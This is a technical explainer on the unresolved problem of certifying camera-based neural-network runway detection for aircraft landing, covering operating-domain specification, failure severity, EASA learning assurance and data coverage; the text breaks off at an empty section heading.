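# Assuring aircraft perception over broad operating conditions: why it remains unresolved

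## Aircraft perception, operating domains and required safety levels

An aircraft perception function uses sensor data, mostly camera images, to work out what is outside the aircraft, such as where the runway is, whether other traffic is near, and which piece of ground lies below. Pilots do this by eye. Neural networks, programs that learn from example data rather than follow written rules, now do it well enough that manufacturers want them on board. But a regulator must certify an aircraft type before it can enter service, which requires the maker to show that the design meets the safety requirements. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. For a learned perception function, the maker needs evidence that it is safe throughout the conditions declared for it. There is no accepted way yet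 to produce that evidence when those conditions vary widely and a failure could kill people.

A much-studied example is a camera that finds the runway during the approach to landing. In poor visibility, an airliner follows radio beams from an instrument landing system (ILS), which needs transmitters beside the runway, or navigates by satellite position. A camera needs neither the transmitters nor the satellite signals, so *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) treats vision-based landing as a backup for when GPS or ILS is degraded or missing.

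### From image to position

The usual design has three stages, which *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) sets out. A neural network finds the runway in the image and crops the picture around it. A second step, also learned, predicts the pixel positions of the runway's features, typically its four corners. The third step is pure geometry. A database supplies the surveyed position of each corner on the ground, and a solver looks for the aircraft position and orientation (together, the pose) from which a camera would see the corners where the network has put them:

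$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left\lVert \hat{y}_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \beta) \right\rVert^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}$$

Here β is a candidate pose, ξ_k the surveyed position of corner k, ŷ_k its predicted pixel position, and proj the camera model that maps points on the ground to pixels. The matrix Σ_k holds the network's uncertainty about corner k, so that less certain corners count for less. The four corners supply two numbers each and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two numbers for checking whether the corners are consistent with one another.

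Small errors in locating a runway in an image can cause large errors in the aircraft's estimated position. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) simulated a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with noise of one pixel on each corner coordinate. They computed protection levels, which are bounds that the true error should exceed only with a set small probability, even if one corner has a large undetected error. At 2 km from the runway, the bound along the flight path exceeded 700 m, and the sideways and vertical bounds lay between 24 and 52 m. An aircraft on a normal three-degree descent is only about 105 m up at that distance. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the bounds shrank to under 140 m along the path, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height. Using other sensors to support vision is common in practice too.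 The landing system in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) took height from the onboard barometer because vision gave less reliable altitudes.

Even in perfect weather, the task changes as the aircraft descends. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, trained a current Airbus detector on 6,730 real images from 230 approaches to 95 airports. On average, 85% of the runway corners were in view. Close to the ground, the two near corners leave the frame, and a solver that relies only on corners lacks the geometry it needs. They therefore also predict the runway's edge lines, 94% of which stayed visible.

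### Wrong answers and missing answers

Such a function can fail by giving no answer, for example because the lens is dirty, the network finds no runway, or a consistency check rejects the runway corners. The crew or autopilot then has one fewer navigation source and can fall back on the ILS or break off the approach and climb away. This takes extra time and adds workload, but it is dangerous mainly when no other means of navigation is left.

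A wrong answer can do more harm. Many runways have pavement before the threshold, the line where the part available for landing begins, and airports often set that line back because of obstacles under the approach. If the network mistakes the start of the pavement for a threshold 300 m further on, the four points still match a runway seen from 300 m closer, to within a few pixels, and the solver returns a position 300 m ahead of the true one. The aircraft then appears about 16 m above the planned three-degree path, and correcting for this means descending onto a path that meets the ground 300 m early. Airliners normally cross the threshold at a height of about 15 m, so the error uses up the whole margin over the obstacles that led the airport to move the threshold. A pilot with a clear view may notice the error, but detection is less likely at night over unlit ground or with nobody on board.

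Navigation engineers call this hazardous misleading information, meaning that the system reports itself as usable while its error exceeds the limit for safe operation. The two spare numbers from the geometry offer limited protection. Bruvik and colleagues point out that with only four corners and an unknown orientation, a consistency check can monitor for only one bad corner at a time, but a misplaced threshold moves two. Some errors are undetectable because the shifted corners exactly fit a different pose.

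The system also can't simply rely on the network's confidence estimate. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) warn that a network may assign high confidence to a severe error on images unlike its training data. A stricter check will withhold some wrong answers, but it will also reject good ones and make the function unavailable more often.

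A missing answer can be a more severe failure than a wrong one, depending on what the aircraft does with the output. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, graded the failures of a learned system that recognises which device is plugged into an aircraft's lighting sockets. Detecting nothing had no safety effect for ordinary cabin lights but was hazardous for the emergency lights. Wrong detections ranged from a lamp of the wrong colour, which also had no safety effect, to a catastrophic case in which the system drives some other device as if it were a lamp and starts a fire.

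### How severity sets the requirement

Certification therefore starts from the function and its possible failures, before anyone settles how to build it. Safety engineers list each failure condition, such as "runway position wrong without warning", and grade it by its worst credible effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The grade fixes how rare the condition has to be and how strictly the maker must develop the parts that could cause it. For large aeroplanes the scheme looks like this:

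| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some extra work for the crew | about 10⁻³, as a reference value | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or higher workload, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
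| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |

A fifth level, E, covers failures with no safety effect. The figures for small aircraft differ, and those for the lightest types are considerably less strict. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour means one occurrence in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, and 10⁻⁵ means one in about eleven years.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) includes an illustrative hazard table that grades "runway not detected" as major and allows it once in 10,000 approaches. It grades an erroneous latitude in the aircraft's position as hazardous, with a limit of one in ten million. The table has no row for a runway detected in the wrong place, but if wrong corners corrupt the position that the aircraft steers by, the stricter limit surely applies.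 On these notional figures, a misplaced runway would have to be a thousand times rarer than a missed one. The grade would also depend on how the detector is used. Failure of a detector that only gives a pilot a second opinion in clear weather might be graded minor or major, while failure of one that steers an automatic landing with no independent check could be graded catastrophic.

Engineers can measure how quickly a pump wears out, but software does not wear out. A programming error is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the triggering input arrives. Conventional practice therefore assigns software no failure rate and instead uses a development assurance level (DAL) to set how rigorously it must be developed. At level A, the developer must produce more evidence than at level D and have more of it independently checked.

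A learned model does not fit this division because it is software but also has an error rate measurable on a set of test images. Durand and colleagues would assign the learned function both a DAL and a failure probability, though they acknowledge that EASA considers an estimate of that probability necessary but insufficient. EASA's current guidance excludes learned components from levels A and B.

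### What learning does to software assurance

The rigour that a DAL demands is largely traceability. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the test results. They must also trace in the other direction, so that a reviewer can find any code that implements no requirement. For a requirement such as "reject altitude readings below −500 m", the reviewer can read the one or two lines of code that implement it.

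A neural network can fail the requirement "locate the runway's corners to within three pixels" even if its code passes every check in the standard. The code is ordinary software, mostly multiplication and addition, and it can be correct while the network puts the runway threshold in the wrong place. The corner positions depend on a set of numbers, often millions of them, that an automatic procedure adjusted until the outputs matched the examples. Durand and colleagues explain why these numbers are hard to trace. Different subsets of them matter for different images, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one number on the output. They are not derived from physics or from a requirement. The network's intermediate stages also represent the image in forms that people generally cannot interpret.

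Another difficulty is that nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle. Engineers therefore train models on example images, which partly serve as the specification. EASA (2026) makes a similar point in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, writing that the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

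Experts disagree about how much of the old approach to keep. Durand and colleagues would leave the model closed and judge it by its performance, much as engineers qualify a piece of hardware, with strict records of the final model and the test data. They consider understanding the inner layers useful for debugging but unnecessary for certification. EASA wants the black box opened "as much as practicable". The closed-box approach avoids relying on explanation methods that are still immature, but assurance then depends almost entirely on tests, whose results apply only to conditions that the test images represent.

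EASA addresses this problem through learning assurance, which its 2024 concept paper defines as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the resulting component meets its requirements, generalises to unseen data and is robust. This component, called the AI/ML constituent, is a bounded group of hardware and software that contains at least one learned model and the processing immediately before and after it. For the runway detector, it would include the cropping and scaling of the image, the network, and the code that converts the network's raw output to pixel coordinates. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA and the company Daedalean extended this to a W. In the first V, developers manage the data, train the model and verify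 it, repeating the cycle until its performance is satisfactory. In the second, they implement the trained model for use on the aircraft and verify the implementation by more traditional means.

### Operational domain and operational design domain

All of this requires stating the conditions in which the function has to work. EASA does so at two levels. The operational domain (OD) covers the conditions, including geography and weather, under which the whole system is designed to function as intended. The operational design domain (ODD) applies to the AI/ML constituent and refines the OD to the level of detail needed to choose data. For example, "approaches in daylight" may be good enough for an OD, but someone collecting training images also has to know how low the sun may be and whether it may shine into the lens.

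Aviation has always set operating limits, but EASA considers the existing practice too informal for learned systems. The operational design domain (ODD) determines which data developers select, how they prepare them, and later what the aircraft monitors in flight. A condition missing from the ODD may therefore be missing from both the training data and the tests, and good test results would not reveal the gap. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use, so applicants must largely work out for themselves how to derive a complete ODD.

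Usage varies outside EASA. Durand and colleagues apply "ODD" to the list of operating conditions together with their expected proportions. The proportions matter for safety, because the overall failure probability is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

with w_i the share of approaches flown in condition i and p_i the probability of failure there. Suppose that wet runways under a low sun make up 1% of approaches and the function fails once in a thousand of them. That condition alone contributes 10⁻⁵ per approach, a hundred times the limit for a hazardous failure in the illustrative table above, however well the function does in the other 99%.

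A domain is narrow when few conditions vary, each over a small range, and broad when many vary widely and in combination. The number of airports is a poor measure of breadth. Clear-daylight approaches to thousands of runways with standard markings still form a narrow domain, because the images resemble one another. Approaches to many kinds of runway, in changing light and weather and with snow or standing water on the surface, form a broad domain. The Airbus training images cover day and night and a range of weather, but they come from 230 approaches to 95 airports, about 2.4 per airport, so they cannot include most combinations of airport, weather and light.

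An applicant can make assurance easier by declaring a narrower operating domain or by giving the function a role in which its errors do less damage. If the domain stays broad and errors could still do serious damage, the safety argument needs several linked pieces of evidence. The applicant must describe the operating conditions precisely enough to test against, measure how much of them the data cover, estimate the failure rate from test results, and justify applying those results to conditions that the tests covered thinly or missed. The aircraft also needs a way to detect, in flight, images that the model was not built for, and a system design that keeps the remaining errors from causing accidents.

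## Describing the operating conditions of a camera-based function

The simplest way to write down an operating domain is as a list of parameters and the values each may take. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts these parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as rain, wind or, for a camera, brightness and contrast. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as its altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters specify whether the function must keep working with a worn or failed component. Where it matters, the list also gives a distribution, meaning how often each value occurs in service.

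### The narrow domain

Much of the research on runway detection shares one definition of the geometry. *LARD* (2023), the paper behind a public set of runway images, introduced a "generic landing approach cone", which covers the positions and attitudes an aircraft may realistically have while landing. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, give its six parameters these ranges:

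| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Along-track distance to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway heading | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

The aiming point lies 300 m beyond the threshold. At the far end of the cone, the aircraft is between about 210 and 370 m up and at most 390 m to either side of the centreline. Cappi and colleagues add that the runway has the standard striped threshold marking, that all of it is visible, that the aircraft is inside the cone of only one runway, and that the approach takes place in clear daylight without cloud or rain. The cone and these conditions make up the narrow domain of the running example.

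The daylight condition came from a limit of the image source rather than an aviation requirement. Google Earth Studio, which supplied the synthetic images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the researchers excluded both from the operating domain. They required a single runway because an object detector alone can hardly tell which of several parallel runways the aircraft should land on. Such limits make the function less useful. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) reports that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

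### Dependencies between parameters

Six separate ranges allow every combination of values within them, including combinations that do not occur in real approaches. Taken literally, the shortest distance in the table puts the aircraft about 150 m past the threshold, with the near corners of the runway behind it. This contradicts the condition that the whole runway is visible. Whether an approach meets the single-runway condition also depends on distance. If two parallel runways are 230 m apart with their thresholds side by side, an aircraft on the centreline of one is within 4° of the other's centreline until it is about 3.3 km from the aiming point. The first 2.3 km of a perfect approach therefore falls outside the domain.

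Bougacha and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, revised the cone so that some ranges depend on others. They allow a roll of up to 30° either way between 6 and 4.5 km before the threshold, 15° from there to 2.5 km, and 10° from there to 280 m, where the new cone ends. A single roll range would have to either allow a 30° bank just short of the runway or exclude one 5 km out. They also widened the yaw range from 10° to as much as 24° and cut the lateral angle from 4° to 3°. The ranges changed between the two papers although the way aircraft land did not, so even the measurable part of the description depends on judgement.

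Most written formats handle such dependencies badly. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, proposes a table in which each row includes or excludes one attribute and gives its values and unit. For the AI/ML constituent, extra columns record the distribution and the sensor that supplies the data. Pilots, engineers and software can all read the table. But it cannot include a value without also including its combinations with every other included value. The paper acknowledges that the format cannot express conditions that involve several parameters or change over time.

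The choice of boundary also affects which detections count as errors. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways whose cone contained the aircraft, and a second that also had to find runways in a margin reaching to twice the permitted limits. Inside the cone, the second detector scored 0.87 on the standard 0-to-1 detection metric, compared with 0.97 for the first, largely because it also reported real runways from the margin, which were counted as false alarms. When those runways were counted as targets, the second detector scored 0.97 and the first 0.91.

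### The broad domain

The broad domain keeps the six geometric parameters and replaces the fixed conditions with lists:

| Factor | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | high sun, low sun ahead, low sun behind, twilight, night |
| Weather | 6 | clear, haze, thin fog, rain, snowfall, broken low cloud |
| Runway surface | 4 | dry, wet, standing water, snow |
| Runway and terrain | 10 | asphalt in grassland, concrete in desert, a runway on a coast |
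| Camera | 5 | clean, dusty lens, wet lens, slightly out of focus, noisy sensor |

These counts are illustrative and do not come from a standard. Each entry is coarse, since "rain" covers anything from drizzle to downpour and "dusty lens" could mean dust over the runway threshold or in a corner of the frame. The factors also depend on one another. Steady rain seldom leaves a runway dry, and snow rarely covers one in a desert. A specification that ignores these dependencies requires data on conditions that hardly exist, while one that removes too many combinations may exclude some that do occur. Combining factors multiplies the number of conditions, which matters for measuring how much of the domain the data cover.

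### From flight conditions to images

A network's input is pixels, so developers have to translate the system's domain, described in terms such as angles and weather, into properties of images. Cappi and colleagues first defined the detector's domain as the infinite set of all images that could be seen while landing on a very large set of runways. That definition is correct but useless for choosing data, so they used the geometry instead. The pose solver's camera model converts ranges on the cone into ranges for the runway's size, shape and position in the image. With a 60° field of view and an image 1,024 pixels wide, a runway 50 m wide spans about 7 pixels from 6 km away and nearly 160 from 280 m.

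The other conditions are harder to convert into image properties. Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing weather as ranges of contrast and brightness, and justifying each conversion. But many weather conditions can produce the same brightness, and a dim image may come from either dusk or a short exposure.

For the content of the scene, they turned to the features that people use to recognise a runway and sorted them by how much a detector should depend on them:

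- Primary features are essential, such as the four-sided shape, the clear edge and the main markings.
- Secondary features support the decision but may be absent, such as a control tower, taxiways or tyre marks.
- Tertiary features should have no influence, such as the colour of the surrounding fields.
- Quaternary features show that the object is something else, such as the cars or central divider of a highway.

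Developers can use the sorting to check a detector for bias. If an explanation method indicates that the detector relied on the colour of the fields, they should remove that bias, perhaps by changing the training data. The sorting also identifies features that a detector must be able to work without, such as heavy tyre marks, which not every runway has. But the usable features depend on distance. A threshold stripe is less than 2 m wide, so from 6 km it covers about a quarter of a pixel. At that range, a stretch of highway can have every primary runway feature that is still visible.

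The translated domain then yields requirements for the data. The images must cover the conditions, show each one as often as it is expected to occur, carry accurate labels and come from a suitable source. Justifying the use of synthetic images in place of real ones is one of the harder parts, and Cappi and colleagues left it to future work.

The DLR framework starts earlier in development. Developers first write a concept of operations, which sets out who uses the system, for what, and in which scenarios, including some beyond its limits. From this they derive the operational domain. They then split the system into functions, identify which ones contain a learned model, and write an ODD for each of those. To do this, they take the relevant attributes from the operational domain, convert them to what the sensor perceives, and add sensor characteristics such as resolution and noise. They also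 search standards and existing data sets for attributes they have missed. Experts then review the result, ideally against further data sets. Finally, developers use the ODD to help choose the model's inputs. The framework follows the 2024 issue of EASA's concept paper, and EASA has since released a proposed third issue for comment.

DLR tried the framework on a collision-avoidance system, a much easier case than a camera. The networks receive a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's relative altitude and the time until the two aircraft come too close. Weather hardly affects these numbers, so the environment section of both ODD tables is empty. For a runway camera, that section would probably be the longest. DLR also assumed that GPS had no error and that pilots reacted instantly. Even so, its ODD for horizontal avoidance has 16 attributes, while an earlier research project had listed six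 for an equivalent function. If specialists differ that much over a handful of numerical inputs, they will surely find it harder to agree on a list for camera images.

### Data inside and outside the boundary

Once a boundary exists, developers can classify data by their position relative to it. Kaakai and colleagues do this for a function used during take-off, with a domain of Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. Their example has too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so the model's own domain starts at 0 ft. The constituent around the model must handle inputs from lower altitudes, for example by keeping them from reaching the model. A model's domain can also be larger than the system needs, which adds robustness.

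Their categories carry over to the runway detector as follows:

| Category | Meaning | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its limits | On the centreline 2 km out, in clear daylight |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | The same approach with exactly 10° of roll |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination the function must handle | 3 nautical miles out, 4° to one side, with 10° of yaw |
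| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the domain | A 30° bank 280 m before the threshold |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | An approach in fog, for the narrow domain |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | A distance of 20 nautical miles recorded as 2 |
| Novelty | Inside the domain as written, but outside it if the list of parameters were complete | A daylight approach with glare across the threshold that the function was never meant to handle |

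Some outliers reveal a mistake in the domain's boundary. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a domain with that limit either excludes them on purpose or is missing a requirement. If their data turn up in service, the developer has to decide whether the exclusion was intended and perhaps extend the limit to Mach 0.5.

Novelty data are more troublesome because they look normal. In the take-off example, the domain lists altitude and Mach number but not air temperature. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so the same airspeed gives a different Mach number on a hot day. The model then receives a pair of values well inside its domain and returns an answer that suits other conditions. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in flight may not catch this, because engineers who knew how to detect such data would already have made the relevant feature a parameter.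 That argument depends partly on how novelty data are defined, since a detector of unfamiliar images might react to glare that nobody had named. A monitor may also detect an answer that falls outside a plausible range. Still, Kaakai and colleagues are right that the main defence is to find the missing parameters during development.

### Factors that nobody listed

An engineer can use physics to narrow down which parameters might be missing from the description of a flight envelope. Air temperature is easy to omit, but an aerodynamicist would know to look for it. A camera image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels holds over a million values, but the narrow domain describes it with six numbers and a few conditions. Cappi and colleagues write that a list of everything relevant "could be infinite", depending on the level of detail.

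Two daylight approaches to the same runway can therefore match in every listed parameter and still give the network quite different images. On one of them, the sun may reflect off a metal roof beside the threshold, an insect may have hit the lens, or a new road may run parallel to the runway. The airport may also have repainted its markings, and the fresh paint can stand out more than the old paint in the training images. Repainting can also cause errors later, when the system calculates the aircraft's position from the runway corners. Bougacha and colleagues found that a public database of runway corners was usually wrong by a few metres, and by more where airports had renewed their markings. Such an error would make the calculated position wrong even if the network had found the corners perfectly.

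Images with the same listed parameter values can look very different. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) degraded 2,212 synthetic runway images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and sensor noise, each at three strengths. Each degraded image kept the recorded position and attitude of the original. The fog violated the clear-weather condition, but a check of the recorded values could not reveal this because the data set doesn't record weather. Dario and colleagues also found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 LARD training images, or 64%, lay inside the cone. A listed condition can therefore go unchecked, either because nobody recorded it or because nobody compared the data with it.

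Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same aircraft poses in fine weather with five image sources, three built on satellite pictures and two on flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from every other source. The sources differed in textures, lighting and three-dimensional modelling, none of which the domain specifies. The result shows that a detector can work on one set of images and fail on another even when both satisfy the same written domain. It does not indicate how much a typical unlisted factor matters on real flights, because switching simulators is a cruder change than repainting a runway.

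This affects the failure probability. The overall probability is a weighted average over listed conditions, but the probability within each condition is itself an average over everything unlisted:

$$p_i = \sum_u P(u \mid i)\, p_{i,u}$$

Here u is a state of the unlisted factors, P(u | i) is how often it occurs within condition i, and p_{i,u} is the failure probability when it does. Suppose a detector fails on 10% of images with strong glare and on one in 100,000 without it. If glare appears in one test image in a thousand, the measured failure rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. At an airport where evening approaches face the sun and glare appears in one image in fifty, the rate is about 2 × 10⁻³, roughly 18 times higher, even though no listed parameter has changed.

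The DLR framework states the underlying assumption that any attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and developers must validate this. They can test a particular attribute they suspect matters, for instance by adding glare to test images and measuring the result, but they cannot test every attribute they left out because the list is endless. The framework acknowledges that it is unclear to developers which patterns in the data matter most to a neural network.

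### Deriving the conditions from data

An alternative is to collect data first and derive the domain from them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) develop such a method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They are also at DLR, and several of them helped write the framework.

The method starts with records of conditions, each a point with one coordinate per parameter. Developers label the records as inside or outside the domain and set some of the inside ones apart for later. They merge near-duplicates among the rest, so that a condition does not gain weight just because the aircraft spent a long time in it. Each remaining inside record x_i then becomes the centre of a smooth bump that falls away with distance, and the bumps combine into a single score:

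$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(x - x_i)\right), \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The matrix Σ_i sets the width of the bump from the distance to the nearest other record, so isolated records get narrow bumps and raise the score only close to themselves. The score α(x) lies between 0 and 1 and is high near many records. If any records from outside the domain score above a set limit, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring one, shrinks the bump that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until all of them are below the limit. It then chooses a cut-off using the inside records held back at the start. With an allowed error rate of 10%, a future record of the same kind has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly placed outside the domain.

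This method handles dependencies between parameters well because the region can bend, split or contain holes. One test used collision-avoidance data that excluded the zone where two aircraft are within 300 ft of each other vertically and within 8 seconds of their closest approach. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses the remaining records, wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that zone. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples of points to exclude.

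The larger test used 622,110 records for vertical collision avoidance and 385,925 for horizontal, and compared the resulting regions with the known domains. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside those domains. But with the 10% budget, it recognised only 59% of the test points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. Christensen and colleagues explain that the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain. The 10% guarantee holds for future records that resemble the collected ones, which were a poor sample of the conditions the system was supposed to handle.

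None of these tests involved images, mislabeled records, or conditions in service that differed from those during development. The researchers state that the region reflects where data are dense and not where operation is safe, so it includes dangerous conditions that were recorded and excludes acceptable ones that were not. They offer the method as one piece of evidence to support expert specification, not to replace it. According to the framework paper, it is also unclear whether EASA's 2024 guidance allows a domain to be specified from collected data, and the paper warns against merely generating one from an existing data set.

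The method moves the problem of unlisted factors to the choice of data, because someone still has to choose the coordinates before it can start. Suppose a team records the six cone parameters on a thousand approaches, some of them with glare. The approaches with glare become points like any others, and the region around them looks the same as if the sun had been behind cloud, so the result doesn't show whether the data included glare.

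The team could add coordinates computed from the images. Dario and colleagues use brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. Fog would change these measures, but a small reflection over one runway corner barely changes an average across the whole picture. Features from a neural network might capture more, but people could no longer read the resulting domain. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison because they would need training, assurance and an operating domain of their own.

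The conditions covered by the data depend on which flights supply it. Test crews tend to fly in good weather and clean the lens beforehand, so their records may mostly cover the conditions that cause the least trouble. Collecting data from a wide range of ordinary flights, without choosing the days, helps because it captures common factors even if nobody has identified them. A factor present on one approach in 100,000 will probably be missing from 10,000 recorded approaches. To capture it, someone has to look for it deliberately, so they must already suspect that it matters.

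## Measuring how much of the domain the data cover

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA sets two objectives for coverage. Under Objective DM-08, applicants should confirm that the declared ODD and their data sets are appropriate, and one expected check is "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". Objective LM-16 concerns tests of the trained model, and the required coverage depends on the purpose of the test. To evaluate performance, such as the error in the estimated positions of the runway's corners, applicants need "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". This presumably means that every kind of weather has to appear in every kind of light, and likewise for every other pair of parameters. To show that the model is stable, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise hardly change its output, they have to cover the whole ODD.

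DM-08 also calls for test data with the "necessary" completeness and representativeness, without giving a number for either. Data are complete if they include every part of the domain, and representative if they include each part about as often as it occurs in service. A test set can have either property without the other. Suppose snow at twilight makes up 1% of approaches, and a detector fails on 1% of those and on 0.01% of the rest. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds covers the rare condition well, but the failure rate on it is about 0.5%, while the rate in service is about 0.02%. Developers can correct this by weighting the results if they know how common each condition is. A representative set of 10,000 images gives the right average but contains only about 100 images of snow at twilight, with perhaps one failure among them.

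EASA wants both properties in the training data, in the validation data that developers use to choose between models, and in the test data. To check representativeness, it suggests statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, that compare the distribution of altitude or image brightness in the data with the expected one. It warns that such parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list all the backgrounds an image might have. Another option is a function that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the intended distribution. Developers would check the function on data from inside and outside that distribution, but they would then need evidence that both the function and the detector work.

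### Counting cells

For completeness, one of the methods that EASA suggests is to cut each parameter's range into intervals, or bins. Together, the bins divide the domain into many-dimensional boxes, or cells, and developers count the data points in each. Some cells describe combinations that cannot occur or that the specification excludes. The rest are admissible, and coverage is the share of them that hold at least one data point:

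$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{occupied admissible cells}}{\text{all admissible cells}}$$

The narrow domain has six geometric parameters. Dividing each into ten bins gives 10⁶ cells, with distance bins about 540 m long and roll bins 2° wide. The broad domain adds five factors with 5, 6, 4, 10 and 5 values, which multiplies the number of cells by 6,000, to 6 × 10⁹, including impossible combinations. At 30 images a second, collecting one image per cell would take about 9 hours of continuous filming for the narrow domain and about 55,600 hours, or more than six years, for the broad one. Both figures assume that no two frames fall in the same cell.

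In real footage, consecutive frames nearly always fall in the same cell. An airliner flying at 70 m/s takes almost 8 seconds to cross one distance bin. In that time the camera records about 230 images, which differ only as much as the aircraft's movement changes the view. If a typical approach reached 50 different cells, the narrow domain would need at least 20,000 approaches and the broad one at least 120 million.

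Images scattered at random would also repeat cells. If n images fall independently into N cells, each with equal probability, the expected coverage is

$$E[r_{\text{cov}}] = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{n} \approx 1 - e^{-n/N}$$

An average of one image per cell therefore gives 63% coverage. The last empty cells take the longest to fill, so covering all 6 × 10⁹ would take an average of about 23 images per cell. The same number of images from ordinary flights would cover fewer cells, because most flights follow nearly the same path.

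Wider bins reduce the count quickly:

| Bins per geometric parameter | Cells, narrow domain | Cells, broad domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 729 | 4.4 million |
| 5 | 15,625 | 94 million |
| 10 | 1 million | 6 billion |

But each cell then represents a more varied set of images. With three distance bins, the nearest one includes views in which the threshold of a 50 m wide runway spans 27 pixels and others in which it spans more than 150. A detector could easily handle one kind of view and fail on the other. With a single bin per parameter, one image is enough to fully cover the narrow domain. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the developer states and justifies the bin sizes.

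### Coverage of a real set of landing images

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of analysis to real landing footage in a joint project of Daedalean and the FAA. The project had more than 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and more than 30,000 synthetic ones. Even if each fell in a different cell, 200,000 real images would occupy only 20% of the million cells in the narrow example above and about 0.003% of those in the broad one.

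They plotted the data two parameters at a time, for example sideways deviation against glide slope, and weather against season. Most images lay close to the centreline on descents of 3.5 to 4.5 degrees, which Balduzzi and colleagues considered a good sign because aircraft normally fly there. They then had to decide what each empty area on the plots meant:

- There were few images from steep approaches far to one side, or pointing well away from the runway at short range, because both are dangerous to fly.
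- There were gaps where the sun was more than 70° above the horizon. This happens only in some parts of the world and for short periods, and the researchers judged that its effect on the camera hardly changes above 70°.
- There were no very long and very narrow runways, because few exist.
- Runways wider than 50 m, desert backgrounds and bad weather needed more data.

All of these empty cells lower the ratio of occupied to total cells equally, unless someone has already removed the harmless ones. Balduzzi and colleagues also computed that ratio for the position parameters, with one to ten bins each, and found that full coverage became harder to reach as the number of bins grew. They concluded that the data were not complete enough, which they had expected for a project of moderate size.

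The analysis combined training and validation images, so it describes the data used to train the network and evaluate it during design. The project did not collect a final test set, the subject of DM-08. Good training coverage doesn't make up for poor test coverage, because a network can perform badly even in conditions it was trained on.

Their figures can also be used to estimate the work of collecting and labeling images. Three two-hour flights in Florida produced just over 40 approaches of about 90 seconds each and, at six images a second, some 20,000 images. A trained person needed roughly 20 seconds to label one image. At that speed, labeling the 200,000 real images took about 1,100 hours, and labeling 6 × 10⁹ images would take about 33 million hours. Software that computes the labels from a surveyed runway and a precisely known aircraft position could avoid most of the labeling, but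 someone would still have to fly the approaches.

### Reducing the number of cells

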